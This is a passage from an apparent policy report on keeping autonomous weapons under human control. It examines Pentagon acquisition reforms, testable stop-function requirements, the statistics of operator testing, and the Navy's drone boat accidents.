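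National and international principles give limited guidance on what operators should be able to do. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine sets of principles from 2019 to 2025 and ranked seven themes by how many sets mentioned each. Reliability, safety and security came first and the human role came last, although the related theme of responsibility and accountability ranked third.

They found it difficult to establish how states apply these commitments in practice. They examined Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom as illustrations, not as a representative sample:

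- In Ukraine, products that companies sell through Brave1, a state programme linking them with the military, reportedly undergo a legal and ethical review. Few details of it are public.
- The British defence ministry requires safe and responsible practices in all projects that include AI, and each of its commands and component organisations has nominated a senior officer for the subject. But the ministry's 2024 procurement model does not explain how this commitment enters a purchase.
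- The Pentagon has ethical principles, a plan for implementing them and the 2023 directive, but public documents leave unclear how programmes apply them on compressed schedules.

This evidence comes from public documents, published research, a closed workshop and interviews with selected officials. Classified specifications could contain detailed requirements for human control, so the lack of such requirements in the public record is weak evidence that none exist. However, this lack leaves new suppliers with little public guidance on what a military customer will expect.

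### Who writes the testable version in the United States?

The 2023 directive calls for "concrete, testable requirements". The under secretary for research and engineering oversees them for all non-AI elements of a weapon. For AI, that office and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer share a narrower task. They must write testable requirements for applying the Pentagon's AI principles and its implementation plan.

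A stop command can cross this division between AI and non-AI elements. The button and the radio do not use AI, but the software that identifies the target does, and perhaps so does the software that decides whether to continue an attack. The radio engineers could meet one time limit and the software engineers another, even if no one had set a limit for the whole sequence, including the operator. The research office has a part in both tasks, so it is well placed to write a joint requirement. However, the directive does not specifically ask for a testable requirement covering human judgment as a whole.

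The AI principles do not define "appropriate" either. The first principle uses the same word: personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The Senate committee's defence bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill largely follows language that Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced. A text from the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed AI-enabled autonomous weapons. A weapon's requirements would need to put a number on "consistently" too. An operator who receives one picture every ten seconds is arguably monitoring consistently, but a munition flying at 50 metres a second covers half a kilometre between pictures.

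### Does a flexible standard have to be vague?

The official reason for leaving "appropriate" undefined is that the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the setting. *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an analysis on the law-of-war site run by the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, reports that US delegates defended this position at talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva in March 2026. More than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or of human judgment and control. The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

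Each weapon can have its own figure for human control, just as each road can have its own speed limit, even though a single reaction time for every weapon would be absurd. The Pentagon could keep "appropriate" in its policy and require each programme office to state what the word means for its weapon in each setting where forces will use it. For a ship's missile defences, the requirement might cover how quickly an operator can switch them off. For a loitering munition over a city, it might cover how late an operator can cancel a single attack.

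The United States also argues that fixed standards would handicap its forces against enemies who have none. This is an objection to strict standards, but a standard can be precise and still be lenient.

A better objection to numerical requirements is that a minimum can become the target, because a company told to give operators four seconds has no reason to give them six. Another is that a figure that suits open country may be wrong for a town, or out of date after a software update. An operator can also have ten seconds and still lack the information to judge. These are good reasons to revise the figures and to examine other things as well, but they do not show that a programme would protect human judgment better without figures.

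Vague wording has also hindered people who want more autonomy in weapons. Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, reports that some Pentagon leaders treated the 2012 directive as a de facto bureaucratic barrier to developing autonomous systems. Depending on how cautious an official is, the same wording can lead them to block a sound weapon or accept a poor one. According to the Lieber Institute analysis, the US approach may offer real operational flexibility but risks becoming "more formal than substantive" without safeguards such as stricter control requirements for high-risk functions.

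### Turning "the operator can stop the weapon" into a requirement

The following figures are illustrative and do not describe any real weapon. A loitering munition is flying towards a military vehicle at 50 metres a second when a bus pulls up beside the vehicle. The picture takes one second to reach the operator, who needs four seconds to notice the bus, decide and press the stop button. The command takes another second to reach the munition. The link delay is therefore two seconds in total, and before the munition responds it travels:

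50 m/s × (2 s + 4 s) = 300 m

If the bus appears when the munition is less than 300 metres away, the operator cannot prevent the strike, however good their judgment. The munition also needs room to turn away. If that takes two more seconds, the minimum stopping distance is 400 metres:

minimum stopping distance = speed × (link delay + human reaction + time to turn away)

A requirement based on typical times would fail whenever the operator or the link was slower than usual, so designers should plan for slow cases. They also have to consider the link failing just as the operator presses the button. Suppose the control station sends the munition a regular signal, and the munition turns away by itself after three seconds without one. The last signal may have left just before the operator pressed the button, so those three seconds add to the other delays.

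| Illustrative values at 50 m/s | Typical case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Link delay, both directions | 2 s | 3 s |
| Human reaction | 4 s | 7 s |
| Time to turn away | 2 s | 2 s |
| **Stopping distance with a working link** | **400 m** | **600 m** |
| Wait before the munition treats the link as lost | 3 s | 3 s |
| **Stopping distance if the link fails at the worst moment** | **550 m** | **750 m** |

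The army would therefore need to require a stopping distance of about 750 metres, and the operator would have to be able to recognise a bus from farther away than that. If the camera shows the difference only at 350 metres, the stop button cannot prevent this mistake, even if it works perfectly. In the typical case, a display that halves the operator's reaction time shortens the stopping distance by 100 metres, while halving the radio link's delay shortens it by 50. If watching several munitions makes the operator six seconds slower to notice the bus, the distance grows by 300 metres, so the requirement also has to state how many munitions one person may supervise.

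The army must also decide what the munition does when it loses its link to the operator. Losing the link does not by itself trigger the 2023 directive's rule on breaking off an attack, because a jammed munition may still be within its intended time and area. But the directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can end an attack even after a failure, and its definition of failure lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes. Since a command cannot get through a fully jammed link, the most natural way to satisfy both definitions is to have the munition break off automatically when it loses contact.

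This rule has a serious military drawback, because an enemy could turn away every munition with a jammer. A shorter wait would reduce the stopping distance, but brief interference would then end many valid attacks. For a tank column in empty desert, an army might reasonably let the munition continue towards a vehicle that the operator has already chosen. The army should then record the exception and the setting, and stop claiming that the operator can always stop the weapon. The munition also needs a safe way to end its flight after breaking off, because it could avoid the bus and still fall, armed, on a house.

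To find out whether the stop function worked, investigators need times from synchronised clocks at both ends of the link. The records should show when the camera took each picture, when the picture appeared on the display, when the operator pressed the button, when the munition received the command, and when it turned. Without all of these times, investigators could not tell whether the operator or the radio link caused a delay. They would also need the munition's position and speed, the state of the link, the software version, what the software had identified as the target, and the number of munitions under supervision.

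The 2023 directive requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit, but it does not list the events to record. Records can also be hard to recover, because a munition that hits its target usually destroys its own memory and a jammed one cannot transmit. The attacks that most need investigating could therefore leave the poorest records, unless the munition carries a recorder that survives the explosion. At a minimum, the control station should save the last picture it received and the time contact ended.

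The finished requirement might read:

> One trained operator shall supervise no more than four munitions. A munition flying at 50 metres a second shall turn away when a reason to stop first becomes visible 750 metres from the target. It shall do so in at least 95 of 100 trials, including trials in which testers cut the link. After turning away, it shall fly to an area chosen before launch and disarm. The control station shall record the time of every picture, command and response, and any loss of contact.

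A tester could use this text to fail a munition. It also requires the army to train its operators and limit each one to four munitions.

### What gets traded away

Each part of that requirement competes with something else the army wants. A better camera and a stronger radio add weight and use battery power, which can shorten the munition's range or leave less room for the warhead. A jam-resistant link raises the price of a weapon that may need to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough to lose without serious military consequences.

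The 2023 directive treats such trade-offs as necessary. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding all risk by never engaging targets. This is sensible, because a weapon that never attacks has no military use. However, the directive gives no figure for what level of unintended engagements is acceptable.

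Range and price can be stated in figures. If a design is too heavy, the programme office can calculate how much range the weapon would lose by keeping the better camera. But unless somebody has measured how far away operators can recognise a bus with each camera, the office can't calculate how much the worse one would hinder them. Under pressure, the office is likely to favour the requirement that has been measured, even if everyone there supports human control.

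A requirement to resist jamming can lead a company to remove the operator altogether. If the army requires a munition to complete its attack under jamming, the company can satisfy it with either a communications link that survives jamming or software that doesn't need a link. The software may well be cheaper and lighter. For example, Goussac and Boulanin report that Ukraine needed low-cost drones to compensate for shortages of tanks and artillery, and that Russian jamming led it to use drones that can carry out part of an attack autonomously. An army that wants to keep its operators involved must also require the stop function to work under jamming, and pay for it.

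Training is easy to cut because the programme office buys the munition while the service trains the crews, and the savings may come years after the contract. If shorter training raised the typical reaction time from four seconds to six, the stopping distance would grow by 100 metres without the company breaking any promise.

Little public evidence shows how particular programme offices have made these choices. Goussac and Boulanin say only that states under acute pressure may knowingly accept weaker governance in return for speed.

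### The shortage of buyers who understand AI

Writing a requirement like the one above takes people who understand both the weapon and its software. An earlier essay by Goussac for SIPRI describes a shortage of AI-literate personnel in today's militaries but gives no figures for its size.

The essay also warns that letting individual units buy their own AI may reduce red tape but leave nobody in the process who can recognize industry hype. Ukrainian units can already buy directly from a Brave1 catalogue of more than 1,000 products, according to Goussac and Boulanin. This helps them get what they need quickly. But a unit that buys a finished drone has not written a requirement for its stop function, so it gets whatever the seller decided to build.

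Sellers have an incentive to exploit a buyer's ignorance. Just Security observes that defence contractors often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a company advertises software which recognises 95% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles. In an area with 20 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles, it would flag 19 tanks and 50 civilian vehicles, so nearly three-quarters of its proposed targets would be civilian. A buyer who knew little about AI might ask only for 95% accuracy, which this software would meet. An AI-literate buyer would ask what mixture of vehicles the company had used in its tests, and would write a realistic mixture into the requirement.

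The 2023 directive provides for certifying testers and operators of autonomous weapons, but not the people who write the requirements. The White House memorandum of June 2026 ordered agencies to hire AI specialists faster and to begin setting up a reserve of outside experts. It also called for an AI curriculum within 120 days, by early October, to teach "relevant personnel" how to use AI systems and what their limits are. The curriculum could help if the Pentagon counts its requirement writers and buyers as relevant personnel. Timing also matters, because a specialist who joins after the Pentagon has signed a contract may notice that it doesn't specify a stopping distance, but the company can then charge for adding one.

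## What happens to the checks when weapons are bought faster?

The Pentagon can buy a weapon under several sets of rules, called acquisition pathways. The pathway determines which documents the programme office must write, which outsiders examine them and how soon troops receive the weapon. Since November 2025 the department's leaders have changed many of these rules to save time, abolishing some checks, shortening others and giving officials more power to waive those that remain.

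### Five ways to buy the same weapon

The Pentagon has six acquisition pathways, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. Four of them suit weapons. A further route is the prototype agreement (formally an "other transaction"), a type of contract that avoids most of the government's standard purchasing regulation. A programme office can combine it with a pathway. The table shows the established rules, some of which the Pentagon is now revising.

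| Route | Intended speed | Main documents | Scrutiny from outside the programme office | Where human control would normally come up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major programmes | No fixed limit; the average is over 12 years | Detailed requirement, purchasing strategy, test plan, independent cost estimate | Senior officials at each milestone; operational testers before full production | The requirement, design reviews and operational tests |
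| Middle tier | Five years | Shorter versions of the same plans | Mostly officials of the service that wants the weapon | The demonstration of the prototype in realistic conditions |
| Urgent needs | Two years | A commander's statement of need and a brief plan | Officials who confirm the need; a quick assessment before deployment | That assessment, then reports from troops |
| Software | One year to a first usable version, then regular updates | Short statement of needs, agreement with users | Users' regular judgments of the software's value | The user agreement and each new version |
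| Prototype agreements | Whatever the parties negotiate | The agreement itself | Varies widely | Wherever the parties write it in |

On the major pathway, several people outside the programme office can ask how an operator will stop the weapon. On the urgent pathway, outsiders may have only one chance to ask, shortly before the weapon leaves for the front, and officials may send it with known deficiencies if they accept the risk. The 2023 directive requires the senior review before fielding on every pathway, but on the faster ones fewer outsiders see the weapon early enough to notice that it needs that review.

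A single weapon can also follow two acquisition pathways at once. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software pathway the preferred one for software in weapons. A loitering munition's recognition software may therefore be bought under different rules from its airframe, and may change several times after the airframe has passed its tests. The stop function depends on both, so somebody has to test them together after each change.

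### The case for speed

The Pentagon has good reason to buy weapons faster. GAO examined 104 of its costliest weapon programmes, on which the Pentagon plans to spend more than $2.4 trillion, and found that major programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. The average will probably rise, because several programmes have postponed intermediate steps without changing their promised delivery dates.

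In Ukraine, both sides often change their radio frequencies, jammers and guidance software within weeks or months. A drone that cannot change as quickly soon stops reaching its targets. If the Pentagon specified a radio link today and fielded it 12 years later, the link would face jammers its designers had not anticipated. Operators would then have to use the weapon unsupervised or go without it. Slow buying can therefore weaken human control as well as military strength.

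Delay can also kill people directly. Soldiers at a base waiting for approval to use a counter-drone weapon are less protected until it comes. An official who refuses a request because a test is incomplete should take this risk into account.

The checks may not cause most of the delay. GAO attributes much of the trouble on the middle tier to technology that was not ready. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered that pathway with immature technologies, and some have ended without a capability that troops could use. Waiving a legal review would not have made the technology work. GAO recommended that programmes intended for rapid delivery start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed. This would also help human control, because operators and testers can learn a component's limits more easily once its design has settled.

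### Checks that the reforms abolished

On 7 November 2025 Hegseth announced an overhaul of the whole buying system. *From DAS to WAS* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Covington, explains that his main memo renamed it the Warfighting Acquisition System and put it on a "wartime footing". Breaking Defense (2025) obtained a draft stating that "every process, board and review must justify its existence" by showing how it speeds up delivery. This standard puts legal reviews and safety tests at a disadvantage. Their defenders can argue that finding a problem early avoids a later redesign, but they cannot measure the savings from an accident that never happened.

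Hegseth also ended the process in which a council of senior officers validated each service's requirements. Critics had complained for years that the process was slow, but it gave officers from other services a chance to ask why a munition had to fly beyond the range of its radio link.

GAO reports that the strategy published with the memo also calls for replacing the "analysis of alternatives", a study that compares ways of meeting a military need before the Pentagon commits to one. For a munition that must work under jamming, this study is a natural place to compare a stronger radio link with software that attacks without a link. The replacement could still include that comparison and make it faster. If it leaves the comparison out, the company may end up making the choice.

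The White House abolished another set of rules in June 2026, when NSPM-11 rescinded a 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the new text kept the earlier language on human accountability but removed layers of review before deployment. President Trump ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, so the old rules may be replaced. The 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, a separate document, stayed in force.

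### Checks that they shortened

NSPM-11 also ordered a review of procurement within 120 days, by 3 October 2026. The review is meant to help agencies obtain the most advanced AI models quickly from several vendors. It does not cover weapons purchases in general, but it could affect decision-support systems built on those models. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI, so the faster buying process and the methods for checking what agencies buy were due at the same time.

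On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, adopted an AI strategy that requires a process for deploying the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Testers would have less than a month to find out how a new model behaves in a military system. Users would also have to relearn the model's weaknesses with each new version. An intelligence officer who has discovered that one version confuses fuel lorries with missile launchers would not know whether the next version does the same.

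The November strategy calls for weapons test plans that fit the size and type of the programme. This could be sensible, since a small jammer does not need as extensive a test plan as a submarine. It could also lead a programme office to treat a cheap munition as a simple one, even though its targeting software may be as hard to test as that of an expensive missile.

The clearest public examples of shortened checks concern counter-drone weapons. Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 requires officials to treat delays in approving them as operational risks, as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported. A Pentagon release, republished as *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), gives the new limits:

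- Lawyers should generally finish a required legal review within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same weapon, in the same configuration and for the same use, unless a material change creates a new risk.
- Tested systems should receive permission to operate on military networks within days or weeks instead of months.
- If an approving official does not act within 30 days, the person who made the request notifies the defence secretary's office.

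Most of this is reasonable. Repeating an identical safety review adds no protection, and the lawyers' ten days do not start until they have the facts they need. Hegseth left the rules on operational use unchanged. But many counter-drone weapons are exempt from the senior review, so the safety and legal reviews are among the few remaining chances for someone outside the programme to examine them. The phrase "material change" also leaves as much room for judgment as the directive's word "substantially", and a service in a hurry has a reason to decide that a new version of the recognition software is not a material change.

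The memo puts more pressure on officials who deny requests than on those who approve them. An official who denies a request must explain why in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work. The release describes no similar report for approvals. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that under a corrected version dated 5 November, officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". There is no matching entry for the risk of approving a weapon that shoots at the wrong aircraft.

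The corrected version also dropped a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular Pentagon lawyer. According to a footnote, Hegseth was removing references to that lawyer's post, which served the new manager for unmanned systems, so the deletion does not show that he abolished the review.

*Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered the creation of this manager's position, which covers both offensive and defensive unmanned systems. Until then the services had run most of their drone programmes separately. One manager could require every drone to have the same stop control, so that a soldier trained on one could stop another, but a poor design could then spread to all of them. The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may change these responsibilities again.

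### Rules that officials can waive

The January AI strategy goes further than shortening particular checks. It lists testing, certification and contracting among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate "blockers". The Department of War also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the research and engineering under secretary. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", which are rules the Pentagon made for itself rather than those in laws passed by Congress.

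The 2023 directive is one of those rules. The published strategy does not mention it and contains no exception for autonomous weapons, though the board is not publicly known to have waived the directive. A cautious lawyer would conclude that the directive's own waiver procedure, through the Deputy Secretary, still applies. A programme manager with a deadline could reply that the Defense Secretary gave the board its power after the directive was issued and listed no exceptions.

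The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of waivers issued under the directive. If the board waived a requirement under the AI strategy instead, the Pentagon might argue that it owed no notice. The congressional committees would have a strong case that notice was still due, since the effect on the weapon would be the same, but they would first have to find out about the waiver.

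The board has a legitimate purpose, because large organisations accumulate rules whose reasons nobody remembers, and junior officials can rarely remove them. The risk comes from combining the board's power with the strategy's view that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That may be true of office software, but for a weapon that chooses its own targets, it depends on how often the weapon chooses wrongly, which the tests are supposed to measure.

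Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth has described barriers in testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", but an untested weapon is also an operational risk. Monthly progress reports on the strategy's leading projects must include measures of deployment speed, but the strategy does not require a measure of how reliably people can stop the systems once they are deployed.

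### How faults move from the test range to the unit

Shorter testing leaves the faults in a weapon and changes who finds them. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a munition ignores a stop command once in every 200 attempts on average. The chance that testers see this at least once in *n* attempts is:

chance of finding the fault = 1 − (199/200)ⁿ

Suppose a munition fails to obey one stop command in 200. A test of 400 attempts has about an 87% chance of revealing the fault. With 40 attempts the chance falls to about 18%, so the munition would probably pass. If operators later sent 1,000 stop commands in combat, about five would fail. Buying more of the munitions would not lower the failure rate, because every copy runs the same software.

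On an uninhabited test range, engineers have instruments on the munition and can repeat the flight the next day. In combat, the operator may see only that the video feed has cut out. The unit may blame jamming, send no report and launch another munition. By the time the fault is identified, the factory may have built thousands of munitions, and the army has to choose between withdrawing them during a war and using them with a known fault.

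But the formula depends on the number of attempts, however long they take. A range that allows ten flights a month needs more than three years for 400, whereas soldiers with cheap drones and a large training area might complete them in a few weeks. A fast programme could therefore test more thoroughly than a slow one if it had enough drones, engineers and test staff, but these are in short supply. Most programmes told GAO that they had workforce problems and were not replacing staff who left. Hegseth also ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office in 2025.

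### The Navy's drone boats

The US Navy has already had control failures while buying autonomous boats quickly. The Pentagon's Replicator initiative, announced in August 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents during tests of boats the Navy was buying in that period.

In one test off California, a drone boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat struck its side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Two competing companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea drone boat had suddenly accelerated while a crewed support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

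Reuters, citing a person with direct knowledge of both accidents, attributed them to a combination of software failures and human error. Communication had broken down between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software from other companies. Each company's product may have worked on its own, but somebody also had to make sure that commands passed correctly between them. The towing accident shows how basic the problem could be, because a boat under tow should not be able to start its engine without its handlers knowing.

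After the accidents, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. The pause kept L3Harris's software out of further trials but did not by itself settle who was responsible for making the boats and the software work together.

The case is weaker evidence against fast buying than it first appears, because the boats failed in tests, where failures are expected, and slower programmes have accidents too. The account of the causes comes from an anonymous source, and the Navy is not known to have published a full investigation. The boats were not attacking anything, so the accidents reveal little about target selection. They do show that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, whose boats were in production during the tests, before it had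 solved simple problems of control. If the Navy had fielded the boats before testing them, sailors would have discovered the same faults beside crewed ships.

Better news came in June 2026, when Defense One reported that a Navy drone boat had rescued the crew of a helicopter that had come down at sea, apparently the first such rescue. A programme can recover from early failures if somebody has the time and authority to correct them.

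### What early users can contribute

The most promising way to buy weapons quickly and keep them under human control is to let future operators try a weapon while its design can still change. Suppose a company gives ten ordinary soldiers a rough version of a munition's control station in the third month of development. Each soldier supervises six simulated munitions, and most fail to notice a bus beside the target. The company can then redesign the display, or the army can limit each soldier to four munitions. Either change costs far less than it would after production had begun.

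GAO found that leading companies develop products through repeated cycles of design, testing and user feedback. The Pentagon has adopted part of this method. Most programmes reported using feedback from users, but few had agreements with them about their role in development. Without an agreement, a programme office can ask soldiers for their opinion and ignore the answer. The 2026 defence act requires the buying system to prioritise users' needs and to check its products directly with users.

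This method conflicts somewhat with the precise requirements that human control seems to need. GAO lists "overly prescriptive requirements" among the causes of delay, and a stopping distance of 750 metres could be one of them. A programme can avoid most of the conflict by specifying the result and leaving the means open. For example, the army could require that a typical operator be able to stop an attack in time, let the company decide how to achieve this, and revise the stopping distance when trials show that it was wrong.

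It also matters who tests the weapon. The Department of War's Swarm Forge project pairs elite combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with AI. Elite troops are good at inventing tactics, but they may be faster and better trained than the soldiers who will eventually use the weapon. If so, a stopping distance based on the elite troops' reaction times would be too short for those soldiers.

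Users also need time away from their other duties to advise designers. In September 2026 the US Army was about to end one airborne battalion's specialised drone mission, which drew on lessons from Ukraine, and return the unit to ordinary infantry work. Four members of Congress from both parties objected, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers with ‘deep concerns’ press Army leadership* (2026). Soldiers who spend months flying drones can tell a designer which warnings they ignore and why, but the Army will find them harder to consult once they return to other work.

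Soldiers cannot do all the checking. They have strong reasons to report a drone that flies back towards them, but less opportunity to notice one that occasionally strikes the wrong lorry 30 kilometres away. Somebody else has to look for that fault and be able to delay delivery if they find it. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, judging its own performance, says in *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months* (2026) that its counter-drone work has shown that "speed and accountability can coexist". According to the Department of War's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS)* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general had planned to examine how the services were following its guidance on testing, buying and using counter-drone weapons, but in June 2026 decided to examine whether the weapons work together instead.

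Small Wars Journal describes NSPM-11 as treating speed and safety as parallel processes instead of sequential gates. Lawyers, testers and users could work alongside the engineers from the first month, which would save much of the time programmes now lose waiting for each office in turn. This would protect human control only if final approval waited for their results. If the delivery date is fixed, a unit could receive the weapon before the test results arrive.

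## Can testers and lawyers tell whether people will control the weapon?

Even when test results arrive on time, they can reveal little about human control. Most weapons tests measure whether the munition flies far enough, finds its target and destroys it. A test of human control must also measure whether typical operators understand what the weapon is doing, notice when it makes a mistake, and stop it in time.

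GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes two kinds of Pentagon testing. In developmental testing, contractors and government staff check a design before production. In operational testing, government testers check whether the weapon works in realistic conditions. Human control is mainly a matter for operational testing, because an engineer who helped design a display is a poor judge of how a tired soldier will read it.

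### Testing the operator as well as the weapon

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that an army flies a loitering munition at an old tank 200 times and hits it 190 times. The hit rate is 95%, but the flights reveal nothing about whether an operator could stop a wrong attack, because none of the attacks was wrong. To learn that, testers have to cause mistakes on purpose without warning the operators. They might run 200 flights in a simulator and make the software choose a bus instead of a tank in 20 of them:

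| What happened in the 20 faulty attacks | Attacks | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The operator stopped the attack in time | 8 | None needed |
| The operator never noticed the bus | 5 | A better picture, or fewer munitions per operator |
| The operator saw the bus but thought the munition was aiming at the tank | 4 | A clearer display of the chosen target |
| The operator pressed the button too late | 3 | A faster link or an earlier warning |

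The operators therefore stop only 40% of the munition's mistakes, even though it hits 95% of the time. Testers also need to count how many of the 180 valid attacks the operators cancelled, because an operator who cancelled every attack would stop every mistake.

Testers can record when an operator pressed the button, but it is harder to measure what the operator understood beforehand, which psychologists call situation awareness. A widely used model by the psychologist Mica Endsley has three levels: perceiving something, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Here the operator would have to see the bus, realise that the software had selected it, and expect the munition to dive within seconds. Testers can pause a simulator, blank the screen and ask about each level, but they can't pause a real munition, and answers given after the flight depend on memory.

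Operational testers have no single standard method for measuring operators' situation awareness. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) argues that this measurement will become both harder and more important as systems use more automation. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, says in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that surveys are often the only way to assess a system's usability and its operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. But operators can't report in a survey that they missed something they never noticed.

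The Department of Defense's manual for these tests, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (December 2024), calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of operators and an evaluation of how people and machine work together. But some of its measures concern only the machine. It describes response time as how quickly the system responds to a user, and workload as how much work the system can handle. A munition could do well on both while its operator reacted too late.

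The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes the department's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as "not yet comprehensive or mature". It also lists subjective, untestable or poorly defined requirements among common problems.

Testers also struggle to insert faults at a realistic rate. In the example, one flight in ten contained a fault, so the operators would soon have learned to look for them. In service, the software might make such a mistake once in 500 attacks, and people who rarely see a machine fail tend to check it less. At that rate, testers would need about 10,000 flights to observe 20 faults. They usually have to insert faults more often, so their results will probably overstate how well operators catch mistakes in service.

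### Why 3,000 trials may be needed

Suppose operators stop the munition successfully in every one of *n* trials. That does not prove that failure is impossible, because a rare failure may simply not have occurred yet. If the true chance of failure in each trial is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians often look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

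(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after *n* clean trials. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure does not make the task hopeless, but it makes it much longer:

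| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Running 3,000 trials at 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours. But a small test gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate. A munition that turned away in 95 of 100 trials would meet the example requirement given earlier for a stop function, but its true failure rate could still be about 10%.

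The formula assumes independent trials, and tests with people often break that assumption. If 30 soldiers each complete 100 trials, the army has 3,000 results from only 30 people. Some soldiers may consistently misread a symbol on the display. If none of the 30 does, the formula gives an upper limit of about 3/30, so as many as one soldier in ten could still misread it. More trials with the same 30 people would not lower that limit. The army would have to test more operators who resemble the soldiers who will use the weapon.

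Testers might save time by testing the software and the operator separately, but they cannot simply multiply the two error rates if the same conditions confuse both. Suppose the software chooses a wrong target in 1 attack in 100, and operators miss 1 in 10 of its mistakes. Multiplying these rates gives one wrong strike in 1,000 attacks. Supporting the two rates would take only about 300 trials of the software and 30 of the operator, all without an error.

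Fog could make both the software and the operator err more often. Suppose a tenth of attacks take place in fog, where the software errs 8% of the time and operators miss 60% of its errors. In clear air the figures are 0.2% and 4.4%. The averages across all weather are still about 1% and 10%, but the munition would strike a wrong target about once in 200 attacks, five times the rate found by multiplying those averages. An operator is a much weaker safeguard when the weapon's camera is also the operator's only view of the target.

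### What simulation can add

Simulation is the obvious way to run thousands of trials. An army could put 30 soldiers at 30 simulated control stations and complete 3,000 trials in about a week. It could also place a crowded bus beside a tank without endangering anybody, cut the operator's link to the weapon at the worst moment, and repeat the same scene with a different display. Trials with operators must run in real time because they measure human reactions, though trials of the software alone can run faster.

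DOT&E accepts in its report that live tests cannot cover every combat situation. It calls for rigorous and continuous checks on simulations, including statistical comparisons of their predictions with physical tests. For the munition, testers might stage 60 of the simulated scenes on a real range and compare how far away operators recognised the bus in each setting. If they recognised it at 750 metres in the simulator but only 500 metres on the range, the simulator's pictures were too clear and its 3,000 clean results would be weak evidence.

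Even if the distances matched, 60 live trials without a failure would, on their own, support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 20. The claim of 1 in 1,000 would still depend on the simulator being accurate for conditions that nobody had tested live. No simulator fully reproduces an operator's fear, or the knowledge that cancelling an attack may leave an enemy free to kill the operator's friends.

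The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends combining several kinds of evidence. Its methods include live and virtual tests, assurance cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use) and runtime assurance. In runtime assurance, a simpler program monitors the complex one and takes over if the complex one goes outside set limits. For example, the simpler program might turn the munition away whenever it approaches the edge of its search area. Testers can examine a simple boundary rule much more completely than a neural network that recognises vehicles, but the rule would not help if the bus were inside the boundary.

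### When an update or a new place voids the result

The 3/*n* limit applies only to the weapon, operators and conditions that the testers sampled. If the company changes the recognition software after 3,000 clean trials, the results are for a version the army no longer uses, though some may still be informative. A new battery warning probably does not affect how the munition chooses targets, but retraining the recognition software could change its behaviour in ways that nobody can find by reading the code.

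The December 2024 manual gives two technical reasons for caution. Training the same kind of AI on the same data more than once can produce different models. Engineers may also compress a model to fit a weapon's small computer, and testers have to consider whether the compressed version still behaves like the one they examined.

A change of place can matter as much. Operators who recognised a bus in a summer desert may not recognise it under snow. Their thermal camera shows differences in heat, so a cold bus with its engine off could be nearly invisible. The stopping distance would be the same, but the operator would see the bus too late. A test can also become outdated without any change to the weapon, for example if the army shortens operator training.

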